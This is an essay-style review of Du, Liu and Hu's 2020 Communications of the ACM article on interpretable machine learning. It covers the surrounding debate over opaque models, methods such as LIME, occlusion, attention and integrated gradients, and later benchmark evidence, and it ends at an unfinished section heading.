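# "Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning" by Du, Liu and Hu (Communications of the ACM, January 2020)

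## The debate over opaque models and the making of the article, 2016 to 2019

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* is a ten-page review of methods for explaining the decisions of complex machine-learning models. Mengnan Du, Ninghao Liu and Xia Hu wrote it at Texas A&M University, and it appeared in the January 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a loan application into a yes or no. Many of the most successful models come with no usable explanation of how they do this. The article opens with a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stopped fire engine, a failure that the engineers who built the car may be unable to explain to passengers who want to know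 why it happened.

### Features, networks and kinds of explanation

A *feature* is one item of input to a model, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a pixel in a photograph. A *neural network* is a model made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on the training examples are mostly right. A large network has millions of weights, and a person could read every one without learning why the network refused a particular loan.

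Such a model is *opaque*, or a black box, meaning people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Models are usually opaque because they are complex, but even a fairly simple model can be opaque to customers if the company selling access to it keeps its workings secret.

Du and colleagues define interpretability as a model's ability to explain or present its behaviour in terms that people understand, and they treat "explainability" as a synonym. They distinguish two kinds by when the interpretability arises. *Intrinsic* interpretability is built into the model's structure. For example, a bank might score loan applications by adding points for a steady job and subtracting points for each missed payment, so the points that determine the decision also explain it. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied to an existing model. For example, after a film service recommends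 a thriller, a second program might add a note about the thriller you watched last week, which may not be the real reason for the recommendation. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model actually does.

A *global* explanation describes how a model works as a whole. For an estate agent's valuation program, it might rank the factors that matter most to house prices across a city. A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the program valued one house at less than the one next door. Du and colleagues connect global explanations with trust in a model and local ones with trust in a prediction. This pair of terms is independent of the other pair, since the bank's points sheet both sets out the bank's general policy and explains any single refusal.

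### Lipton's complaint

By 2016, researchers had many methods for explaining models, but it was unclear whether the methods had a common purpose. In a workshop paper that year, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term had no settled meaning and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term had no settled meaning. CACM published a revised version of the paper in October 2018.

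Lipton began by asking why anyone wants an interpretation. Models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with the right answers, which requires no explanation, so people who ask for one must want something that the score doesn't measure. Lipton found five such motives. He is critical of the most obvious one, trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, he argues, a good enough score supplies it and interpretability is unnecessary. Trust might instead mean ease of mind, or a willingness to hand over control. When handing over control, it matters which examples the model gets wrong as well as how many, because relying on a model that errs only where people also err is no worse than relying on people.

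Other researchers hope to learn about causes. The associations a model learns may not be causal, but interpreting the model might suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Lipton used *transferability* for the worry that a model will be used in conditions unlike those of its training, sometimes because people change their behavior in response to it. For example, borrowers can improve one factor in their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. *Informativeness* covers cases where a person makes the decision and wants useful information from the model, as when a diagnostic program shows a doctor similar past patients. The remaining motive is fair and ethical decision-making, which accuracy alone does not ensure, since a forecast of who will reoffend can be accurate and still discriminate by race.

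In the 2016 paper, Lipton linked this last motive to new European Union rules and the "right to explanation" that some readers found in them. He argued that to satisfy such a right, an explanation would have to rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and people would need a way to contest those claims and overturn the decision. An explanation that merely soothed people would not be enough. The CACM version mentions the right only in passing.

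Lipton then divided the methods into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. He considered transparency at three levels. A whole model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, one question in a decision tree (a branching series of questions) might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure, and one example is a proof that training will always reach a single solution.

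These distinctions undermine the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and mathematicians understand its training well. But nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of features, and the model stops being decomposable if engineers have heavily processed its features. Individual weights can also be misleading. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are interpretable by nature, and pointed out that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

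Du and colleagues put exactly these three families in their intrinsically interpretable class. They concede that a linear model's weights become harder to understand when it has more features than a person can take in, which is much of Lipton's point, but they do not change the class.

Lipton saw both advantages and risks in post-hoc explanation. It is the only kind people can offer for their own decisions, because they can't directly observe how their brains work, and it doesn't affect the model's accuracy. But people also give reasons that are not the real ones. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites admissions decisions that colleges attributed to virtues such as leadership but that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. If researchers tune a method until its explanations please users, they may train machines to produce similarly misleading explanations. Lipton asked only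 that anyone who claims interpretability say which kind, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations state their purpose and show that they achieve it.

### A programme and a definition

While Lipton was asking what interpretability meant, the US Department of Defense was funding research on it. Its research agency, DARPA, launched an Explainable AI programme in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that built systems, including one from Texas A&M, and another that studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA considered an explanation good if it helped the person who depended on the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue. The evaluation plan therefore called for experiments in which people did the same task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none.

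CACM published another article on the subject, by Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, in June 2019. They agreed that few researchers had tried to define the goal, and they defined a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. This is a weaker requirement than Lipton's simulatability. Anyone who can work through the whole calculation can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a program might judge whether a film review is favourable by adding up weights for thousands of words. No reader will redo the sum, but anyone can look up the weight for "dreadful" and see how deleting the word would change the total.

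Weld and Bansal preferred models that pass this test by design. Their main example starts from the generalized additive model, whose output is a sum:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here each x is a feature, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that shows how the output responds to that one feature. A loan officer can see the effect of a higher income from the income curve alone, and can redraw the curve if it seems absurd. The version that Weld and Bansal favour adds terms for pairs of features. This makes the model more flexible but harder to understand, since fifty features make 1,225 possible pairs. They thought such models could rival opaque ones in accuracy when there are a moderate number of meaningful features, though researchers dispute this. They conceded that neural networks do much better on images, sound and text, where the features run into the millions, and that post-hoc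 explanation may be the only option there.

A complete trace of a large network's calculation would be faithful but incomprehensible, while any simplification that people can follow leaves something out, and may omit something important without the user knowing. Weld and Bansal proposed letting the user keep asking questions. In their example, a program correctly labels a photograph as a fish. The user asks why, and begins to suspect that the program is relying on the background. The user then calls up the training pictures that most influenced the answer, some of which contain sea anemones, before cutting the background out of the photograph and running the program again.

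The final step is the most convincing because it tests the original model rather than a simplified account of it. Asking for more detail is weaker, since it may produce only a longer approximation. Weld and Bansal also report a psychological finding that people who hear an explanation for a claim become more inclined to believe the claim. This should worry anyone who designs such a system, because a user may be satisfied with an explanation and still be misinformed.

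### From preprint to print

Du, Liu and Hu wrote their review during this debate. They posted it on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in July 2018, three months before Lipton's article appeared in CACM, and revised it in December 2018 and May 2019. CACM published it online on 20 December 2019 and in print in the January 2020 issue, on pages 68 to 77. CACM also released a video in which Du and Hu discuss the article.

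The first abstract promised a discussion of "interpretation design principles", which the last one replaced with "designing user-friendly explanations". The final preprint already contains the passage on explanations for lay users, including the example of a rejected mortgage, almost word for word as CACM printed it, so the change came at least seven months before publication. An earlier reference list for the preprint lacks two works cited in that passage: one by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on telling people what would have to change for a decision to go the other way, and one by Tomsett and colleagues on the different people who might need an explanation. Du, Liu and Hu therefore seem to have written the passage, or at least given it its present form, between July 2018 and May 2019. It brought the review closer to DARPA's concern with end users, though they do not say whether DARPA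 prompted the change.

When the article came out, Du and Liu were graduate students in Texas A&M's Department of Computer Science and Engineering, and Hu was an assistant professor there. In their acknowledgements they thank four anonymous reviewers and list two grants from the National Science Foundation and one from DARPA. They do not name the DARPA programme, but it was probably Explainable AI, since Texas A&M's team was working in those years on mimic learning, in which a simple model learns to copy a complex one, and the article also covers that technique. By the spring of 2019, J.P. Morgan had also given Hu a faculty research award to build a system that explains the reasoning behind a machine's decisions, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Machine learning meets finance* (2019).

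The article has 40 references, 36 of them from 2014 or later. Only four of the 40 are the authors' own papers, including the only two from 2019. But two of these four supply the only examples in the passage on explanations that draw on a network's inner layers. Du and colleagues call the results of these two methods promising, and they may well be right, but they are judging their own work.

The reference list includes neither Lipton nor Weld and Bansal. Weld and Bansal's article came out a month after the last revision of the preprint, which may excuse its omission, but Lipton's paper had been in circulation since 2016 and had appeared in the same magazine, so timing does not excuse leaving it out. Du and colleagues cite Christoph Molnar's online book *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) for the division between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability, although Lipton had drawn a very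 similar line two years earlier. They take their definition of interpretability from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Much of what they recommend for lay users comes from Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, which Weld and Bansal also used.

Lipton's absence from the article matters for more than credit, because he started from a problem that Du and colleagues mention late in the article, that there is still "no consensus on what interpretability means". This problem led him to ask what each kind of explanation was supposed to achieve before asking how to produce one.

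## The article's classification and its techniques

Du and colleagues combine their two distinctions into three families: intrinsically interpretable models, post-hoc global methods and post-hoc local methods. The first family includes models that people can understand as a whole and models for which people can understand only the reasons for single predictions. Du and colleagues argue that intrinsically interpretable models give undistorted explanations but may predict less well, while post-hoc methods keep the original model's accuracy but only approximate what it does.

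### Models built to be understood

Restricting a model during training can make it interpretable. A *sparsity* constraint penalises the use of many features, so a lender's score might use four facts about an applicant instead of forty. A *monotonicity* constraint lets the output move in only one direction as a feature rises, so a higher income can never lower the score. Engineers can also prune a decision tree by replacing branches with a single answer. Du and colleagues write that pruning encourages long, deep trees over wide, balanced ones, which is puzzling because cutting off branches can't make a tree deeper.

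The article also describes constraints for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small pattern detectors called filters across them. One method adds a penalty during training that encourages each filter in the higher layers to detect a recognisable object. Another builds the network from capsules, which are groups of neurons whose joint output can describe an object's position and pose.

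According to Du and colleagues, all these constraints reduce accuracy. The constraints can also slow training. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models optimised for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

*Mimic learning* starts from an existing complex model. Engineers feed it many inputs, record its outputs, and train a decision tree to reproduce them. Du and colleagues cite one project that converted an ensemble of trees into a single tree and another that trained a tree to copy a neural network. The second project chose additional inputs during training to keep the tree from merely memorising a small sample. Du and colleagues report that such trees predict about as well as the original models.

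Du, Liu and Hu class a decision tree trained to copy a network as an intrinsically interpretable model. This is right if a lender discards the network and uses the tree. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University made this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time wrongly explains the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even a copy that almost always agrees with the original may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that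 COMPAS might not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin also called it a "myth" that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Du and colleagues say only that there is "often" a trade-off, so the disagreement is about how common such trade-offs are. Rudin thought they were uncommon when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as in a table of loan applicants. She reported that a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information.

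Rudin's deeper objection is to how researchers measure the trade-off. They usually run several algorithms on one fixed dataset and compare the scores, but in practice analysts look at the results, correct the data and try again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from understanding a model well enough to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Interpretability can therefore raise accuracy over the course of a project.

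Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested the narrower claim in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (the sum of curves that Weld and Bansal recommended) with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets. Five of the alternatives were opaque, including CatBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees. After 68,500 runs, the researchers concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" for tabular data.

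Since then a stronger kind of opaque model has appeared. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often mostly synthetic, and then makes predictions for a new table from the examples in it, without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that ranks such models alongside older ones on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with default settings has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means a model should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. The table shows four entries from the leaderboard of autumn 2026, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The explainable boosting machine is an additive model with terms for pairs of features.

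| Model | Type | Elo | Average error gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | opaque, foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost | opaque, many trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine in about 70% of comparisons, but the average difference in error is modest, which fits what Kruschel and colleagues found. Kumo-Tabular should beat the explainable boosting machine in about 98%. So the best opaque models now have a clear advantage on fixed tables that they did not have when Rudin wrote.

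The size of the advantage varies by dataset. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worst where the outcome depends on many features acting together, because a sum of separate curves can't represent such combinations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a small but real gap, with an opaque model scoring 0.917 and an additive one 0.900 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. But in a health survey analysed in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for a foundation model. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, which took the foundation model more than nineteen minutes.

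Benchmarks may also make opaque models look better than they are by testing them on data similar to their training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed whole regions of 22 datasets before training, then tested models on those regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another ensemble of trees, on 18 of the 22. However, it includes a term for every pair of features, so a person would struggle to read it for a table with fifty columns.

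None of these comparisons rebuts Rudin's argument from the New York grid. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they test models without reworking the features, and that doing so could change the ranking. The cautious claim by Du and colleagues still holds for fixed datasets, and it is stronger for images, where Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains. But a lender that can improve its data over time has less reason to accept the claim.

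### Attention

The models described so far are globally interpretable. Du and colleagues' main example of a model that explains single predictions is a network with *attention*. At each step, the network gives every part of the input a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and bases its next output on the weighted average. In a translation program, the word "dog" might get most of the weight when the program produces "chien". For a program that captions photographs, researchers can display the weights as bright patches on the picture, with a separate display for each word of the caption. Du and colleagues say these displays let users see which parts of the input the model attends to, and they don't mention any weakness of the method.

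In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that changing the attention weights often had little effect on a model's predictions. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction, which *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes as one of their key arguments. If a model makes the same prediction about a film review whether the weight falls on "dreadful" or on "the", highlighting "dreadful" does not show why it made that prediction. Part of the problem is that the weights apply to the network's internal states. In a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, the state at the last word already contains information from earlier words, so a heavy weight there may reflect a "not" near the beginning.

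Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. They are right that several accounts of a decision can be true at once. But this makes displaying attention weights less useful, because a user who sees one set of weights still doesn't know whether the prediction depended on them.

Researchers have not settled the argument, though many now treat attention as a clue that needs testing. *Explainable Statute Prediction* describes a program that predicts which laws apply to a court case. To check its attention weights, the researchers delete the sentences with the highest weights and see whether the prediction changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly concerned programs that classify texts, and it extends the tests by directly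 shifting the attention in models that generate text. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, generally do better than attention alone. In each case, the evidence that a word mattered comes from something other than the attention weight, so attention is a weak example of a model that explains itself.

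### Explaining a whole model after training

For models with meaningful features, Du and colleagues recommend measuring each feature's importance. The first method they describe, *permutation importance*, works on any such model because it needs only the model's predictions. Suppose a bank's loan model correctly predicts whether applicants repaid for 90% of past applicants. The bank shuffles the income column, so that each applicant has somebody else's income, and accuracy falls to 70%. With the incomes restored, shuffling only credit history lowers accuracy to 85%, and shuffling only debt lowers it to 82%. The drops are 20, 5 and 8 percentage points, so income matters most to the model's accuracy, followed by debt and then credit history.

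Du and colleagues call this method robust and efficient, and note that it doesn't require features to be on the same scale. They don't mention what happens when features are correlated. High earners tend to have large mortgages, so shuffling incomes creates some applicants with low incomes and large mortgages. The training data contained few such applicants, so some of the 20-point fall may come from the model's poor predictions for them.

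Correlation can also hide a feature's importance. If people with heavy debts have usually missed payments as well, debt and credit history contain much of the same information, so the model can still use one when the bank shuffles the other. Shuffling both together might lower accuracy by 30 points, even though the drops from shuffling each separately add up to only 13. The bank would therefore be wrong to assume that it can safely ignore low-ranked features.

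Other measures use the model's internals. In a linear model, the weights show importance, but only if the features share a scale, since recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds makes its weight a thousand times larger. For ensembles of trees, Du and colleagues list three measures: how much accuracy improves when a tree splits on the feature, how many examples the feature affects, and how many splits use it. These can disagree, because a feature that a tree uses only once, at the top, affects every example but counts as a single split.

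A neural network that takes in raw pixels has no meaningful features to rank, so researchers try to find out what its neurons respond to. In *activation maximization*, they search for the image that excites a chosen neuron most:

x* = argmax f(x) − R(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the neuron's activation (the number it outputs) for that image, and R(x) is a penalty, called a regularizer, that grows as the image becomes less natural. The search starts from random noise. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect f(x) − R(x), adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that value, and repeats this many times. The result, x*, shows the kind of image that strongly activates the neuron.

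The penalty is necessary because most possible images look like static. Even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the network learned from photographs, which make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Without R, the search can easily produce a fine-grained pattern that strongly activates the neuron but that no person would recognise. Du and colleagues call such a result an *artifact*, because it comes from the search and doesn't show how the network behaves on ordinary pictures.

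Simple versions of R penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels or extreme pixel values. A stronger version limits the search to pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. Du and colleagues report that this greatly improves the results. It also makes them harder to interpret, because the generator will produce something realistic for almost any neuron, and some of what people recognise in the picture may come from the generator.

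Du and colleagues conclude from such pictures that, in networks trained on photographs, neurons in the lower layers detect corners and textures, those in the middle detect parts such as faces and legs, and those near the top respond to whole objects or scenes. They also conclude that a single neuron may respond to several related things, such as human and animal faces, and that the network represents each object through many neurons, some of which also help represent other objects. Later research has complicated this account.

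For recurrent networks trained on text, researchers have instead looked for the real passages that activate a neuron most, which avoids artificial inputs. One study found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, but found no clear meaning for most neurons. Another found that a language model's lower layers captured grammar and its higher layers word meaning in context.

### Explaining one prediction

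Local methods usually score each feature's contribution to one prediction, which is called *feature attribution*. Some need only the model's outputs, and Du and colleagues warn that explanations from these methods are not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision.

The best known, LIME, assumes that even a complicated model behaves simply close to any one input. To explain a refused loan, the program invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, asks the model to score each, and fits a linear model to the results. In the version that Du and colleagues describe, it chooses the weights w that minimise

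Σ (f(z) − w·z)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where z is an invented applicant and f(z) is the original model's score. The first sum keeps the linear model close to the original. The second pushes weak weights to zero, so that the explanation names only a few features, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

Local linear explanations can fail because, as Du and colleagues say, a model may not be linear even locally. If a model rates 45-year-olds as the safest borrowers and everyone younger or older as riskier, the best straight line around a 45-year-old is flat, so age gets a weight near zero. Du and colleagues suggest if-then rules for such cases. Simple errors are also easy to miss. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes how reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation. The researchers then added a check on a model whose correct answer they knew.

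*Occlusion* replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value and records how the prediction changes. Removing the feature altogether would be more direct, but few models accept an input with a gap in it. Suppose a loan model computes

score = 2 × income + history − debt

in standardised units, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with low income, an average credit history and high debt, written (−1, 0, 1), scores −3 and is refused. Replacing each feature by 0 gives the following results.

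| Feature replaced | New score | Contribution to the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | −2 |
| Credit history | −3 | 0 |
| Debt | −2 | −1 |

Low income hurt the application most, but an average income or average debt alone would not have been enough for approval. The model uses credit history, but it contributes nothing here because this applicant's history is already average. If the bank had compared the applicant with someone whose history was 1, its contribution would have been −1. The explanation therefore depends on which neutral value someone chooses.

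Du and colleagues raise a related problem with images. A green patch placed over part of a photograph may hide an object, but the model may also process the patch as grass. Occlusion is also slow, because the model has to run again for each feature, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

The contributions add up to −3 here because the model is a simple sum. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has either a high income or a spotless record, and an applicant has both. Replacing either one alone doesn't change the approval, so occlusion gives both a contribution of zero. Shapley-value methods such as SHAP address this problem by averaging a feature's effect over different combinations of the others, but Du and colleagues don't cover them.

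The remaining methods use the internal workings of a neural network. The quickest computes the *gradient*, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature, rather than how much each feature contributed to the output. For the loan model, the gradient is (2, 1, −1) for every applicant. It therefore ranks credit history and debt equally, while occlusion attributes none of this refusal to credit history.

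A gradient takes only a few passes through the network, even for a large photograph, and researchers usually display the result as a heatmap. Du and colleagues concede that these heatmaps are noisy and often highlight irrelevant areas. Some variants discard negative values on the way back through the network, and others pass back shares of the final score. Rudin's complaint about all of these methods is that a heatmap can show where the relevant pixels are without explaining what the network did with them. She showed two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog that looked essentially the same, although one explained the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

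A *learned mask* makes occlusion faster. A program adjusts a mask over the whole picture, rather than covering one patch after another, until it finds the areas that matter most to the prediction. This takes hundreds of passes and, like activation maximization, needs a regularizer to avoid artifacts. Training a second network to produce the mask in a single pass is much quicker, but the explanation then comes from another opaque model, which may have its own faults.

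Finally, some methods use the network's intermediate layers, which gradient-based and mask-based methods ignore. One reconstructs an image from the information retained in a higher layer and uses a mask to mark the object's location. Another follows information through a recurrent network and divides the prediction into a contribution from each word. Du and colleagues developed both methods. They argue that using the intermediate layers keeps explanations close to the network's normal behaviour, which reduces the risk of artifacts. These are the only local methods for which they mention no drawback, and the only direct comparison they print is a set of heatmaps for one photograph.

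## What the article says explanations are for, and its warnings

When a self-driving car fails to brake for a stopped fire engine, a passenger has to decide whether to get into the car again, and an engineer has to find the fault. Du and colleagues expect explanations to help both. They write that explanations will increase users' trust and encourage them to adopt machine-learning systems, and that developers who understand why a model might fail can make it safer.

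These benefits can conflict. An accurate explanation of why the car missed the fire engine would probably, and rightly, reduce passengers' trust. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give a better reason to want explanations, which is that people often can't fully specify what a system should do. They argue that systems that sort mail by postcode or keep aircraft apart need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. But nobody can list every situation a car will encounter, so ordinary tests will miss some failures that explanations may reveal.

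### Checking what a model relies on

The article says explanations can be used for model validation, debugging and knowledge discovery. Validation means checking whether a model relies on real evidence or on biases in its training data. The main example is *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), which examined three neural networks that answered questions about photographs, tables and passages of text.

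The researchers scored each word of a question with *integrated gradients*, a form of feature attribution. Instead of taking the gradient at a single point, this method starts from a neutral baseline, in this case an empty question, moves gradually towards the real question, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the probability of the network's answer, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path between them. The scores add up to the difference between the probabilities at the real input and the baseline. In the loan model from the previous section (score = 2 × income + history − debt), the gradient is the same everywhere. So for the refused applicant at (−1, 0, 1), with an average applicant as the baseline, the method gives −2 for income, 0 for history and −1 for debt, the same as occlusion.

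The network that answers questions about photographs was asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and it correctly answered "very". The scores showed that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", so the researchers changed some of the other words. The network still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast they were speaking. The researchers then replaced the subjects of many questions with unrelated nouns such as "childhood" or "tweet". The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Even with no question, it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy by relying on the photograph.

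Mudrakarta and colleagues also added phrases that didn't change a question's meaning, such as "in not a lot of words". They built some phrases from words that often had high scores and others from words with low scores. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if the network still answered correctly whichever phrase in the set was added.

| Network | Original accuracy | With high-scoring phrases | With low-scoring phrases |
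|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The control in the last column shows that adding any phrase does some damage, but words chosen using the scores do much more. This is good evidence that the scores reflected how the networks worked.

The table network was sometimes right for the wrong reason. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose the first row, which was correct only because the table listed the nations by rank. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the test with altered tables.

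Other researchers had already found that adding a misleading sentence to a text passage could fool a network. Mudrakarta and colleagues analysed 1,000 such attempts. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the network had relied on in the question, 37% of attempts succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest.

Du and colleagues report that the networks' weakness came from inadequate training data. Mudrakarta and colleagues do suggest better training data as a remedy, but they conclude in their abstract that the *test* data were inadequate, because a network could score well on them while ignoring most of the question. A developer who improves the training data but keeps the same test may never find out whether the weakness is gone.

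### Debugging

Debugging starts from a mistake the model has made. The article's example is the *adversarial input*, which makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence even though a person would easily recognise it. Weld and Bansal show a well-known case in which an invisible change to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon.

Such tiny changes can work because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of about 0.01 or -0.01, then adds the results to get a score. An attacker adds 0.01 to each number with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each number with a negative one. The score rises by about 15, although no part of the picture looks different.

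Du and colleagues argue that explanations can help people find the weakness behind such a mistake and use their knowledge to correct it. This is plausible, but they give no example of anyone doing so. The question-answering study comes closer to one, reporting that another table network gained 7% in accuracy when its developers added altered tables to its training.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

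To illustrate knowledge discovery, Du and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk. They write that this "turns out to be true", because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. Weld and Bansal present the same pattern as a dangerous error, because the model would badly underestimate the risk for a patient with asthma who had not received that treatment.

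Both accounts go back to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015). In the mid-1990s, a research project compared several models that might help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. A system that learned if-then rules produced the asthma rule. Neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers rejected them because they were sure the networks had learned the same pattern and couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They chose logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight.

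Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with terms for pairs of features on data from 9,847 patients in the same project. That model learned the same pattern, as Weld and Bansal say, but Du and colleagues are also right that a rule-based model produced the rule.

They differ over what "true" means. The pattern is true of the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But Caruana and colleagues say that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

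Weld and Bansal are therefore right about the project's intended use of the model. For other uses the pattern may be harmless. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would get better predictions by keeping the pattern. Caruana also reports that the doctors on the project thought the pattern was "probably" real and suggested prompt, intensive treatment as the reason, but the 2015 paper states this reason as a fact.

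The case is also a weak example of new knowledge, because the doctors already considered asthma a serious risk in pneumonia. The interpretable models were useful because they revealed something that needed checking. The additive model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before anyone used the model.

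### Faithful explanations and normal inputs

The article's first research challenge is to design methods whose explanations "truly reflect the model behavior under normal operation conditions". Du and colleagues say this requires explanations to be faithful to the model and to describe what it does with normal inputs. A post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful, giving a reason that makes sense to people while the model works in an entirely different way.

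The second requirement matters because many methods run the model on inputs they have made up. A program explaining a loan refusal might invent a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of credit history. The explanation may accurately report the model's score for this applicant but reveal little about how the model treats real ones. Du and colleagues call explanations and artifacts "two sides of the same coin" because the search that finds an informative input can just as easily find a nonsensical one.

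Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would make the network predict an average grade. The data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student. These explanations were faithful in a narrow sense, because the network would have predicted an average grade for the imaginary students, but they were useless. Measuring changes relative to how much each feature normally varies brought the grade averages back into a sensible range.

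### Measuring an explanation

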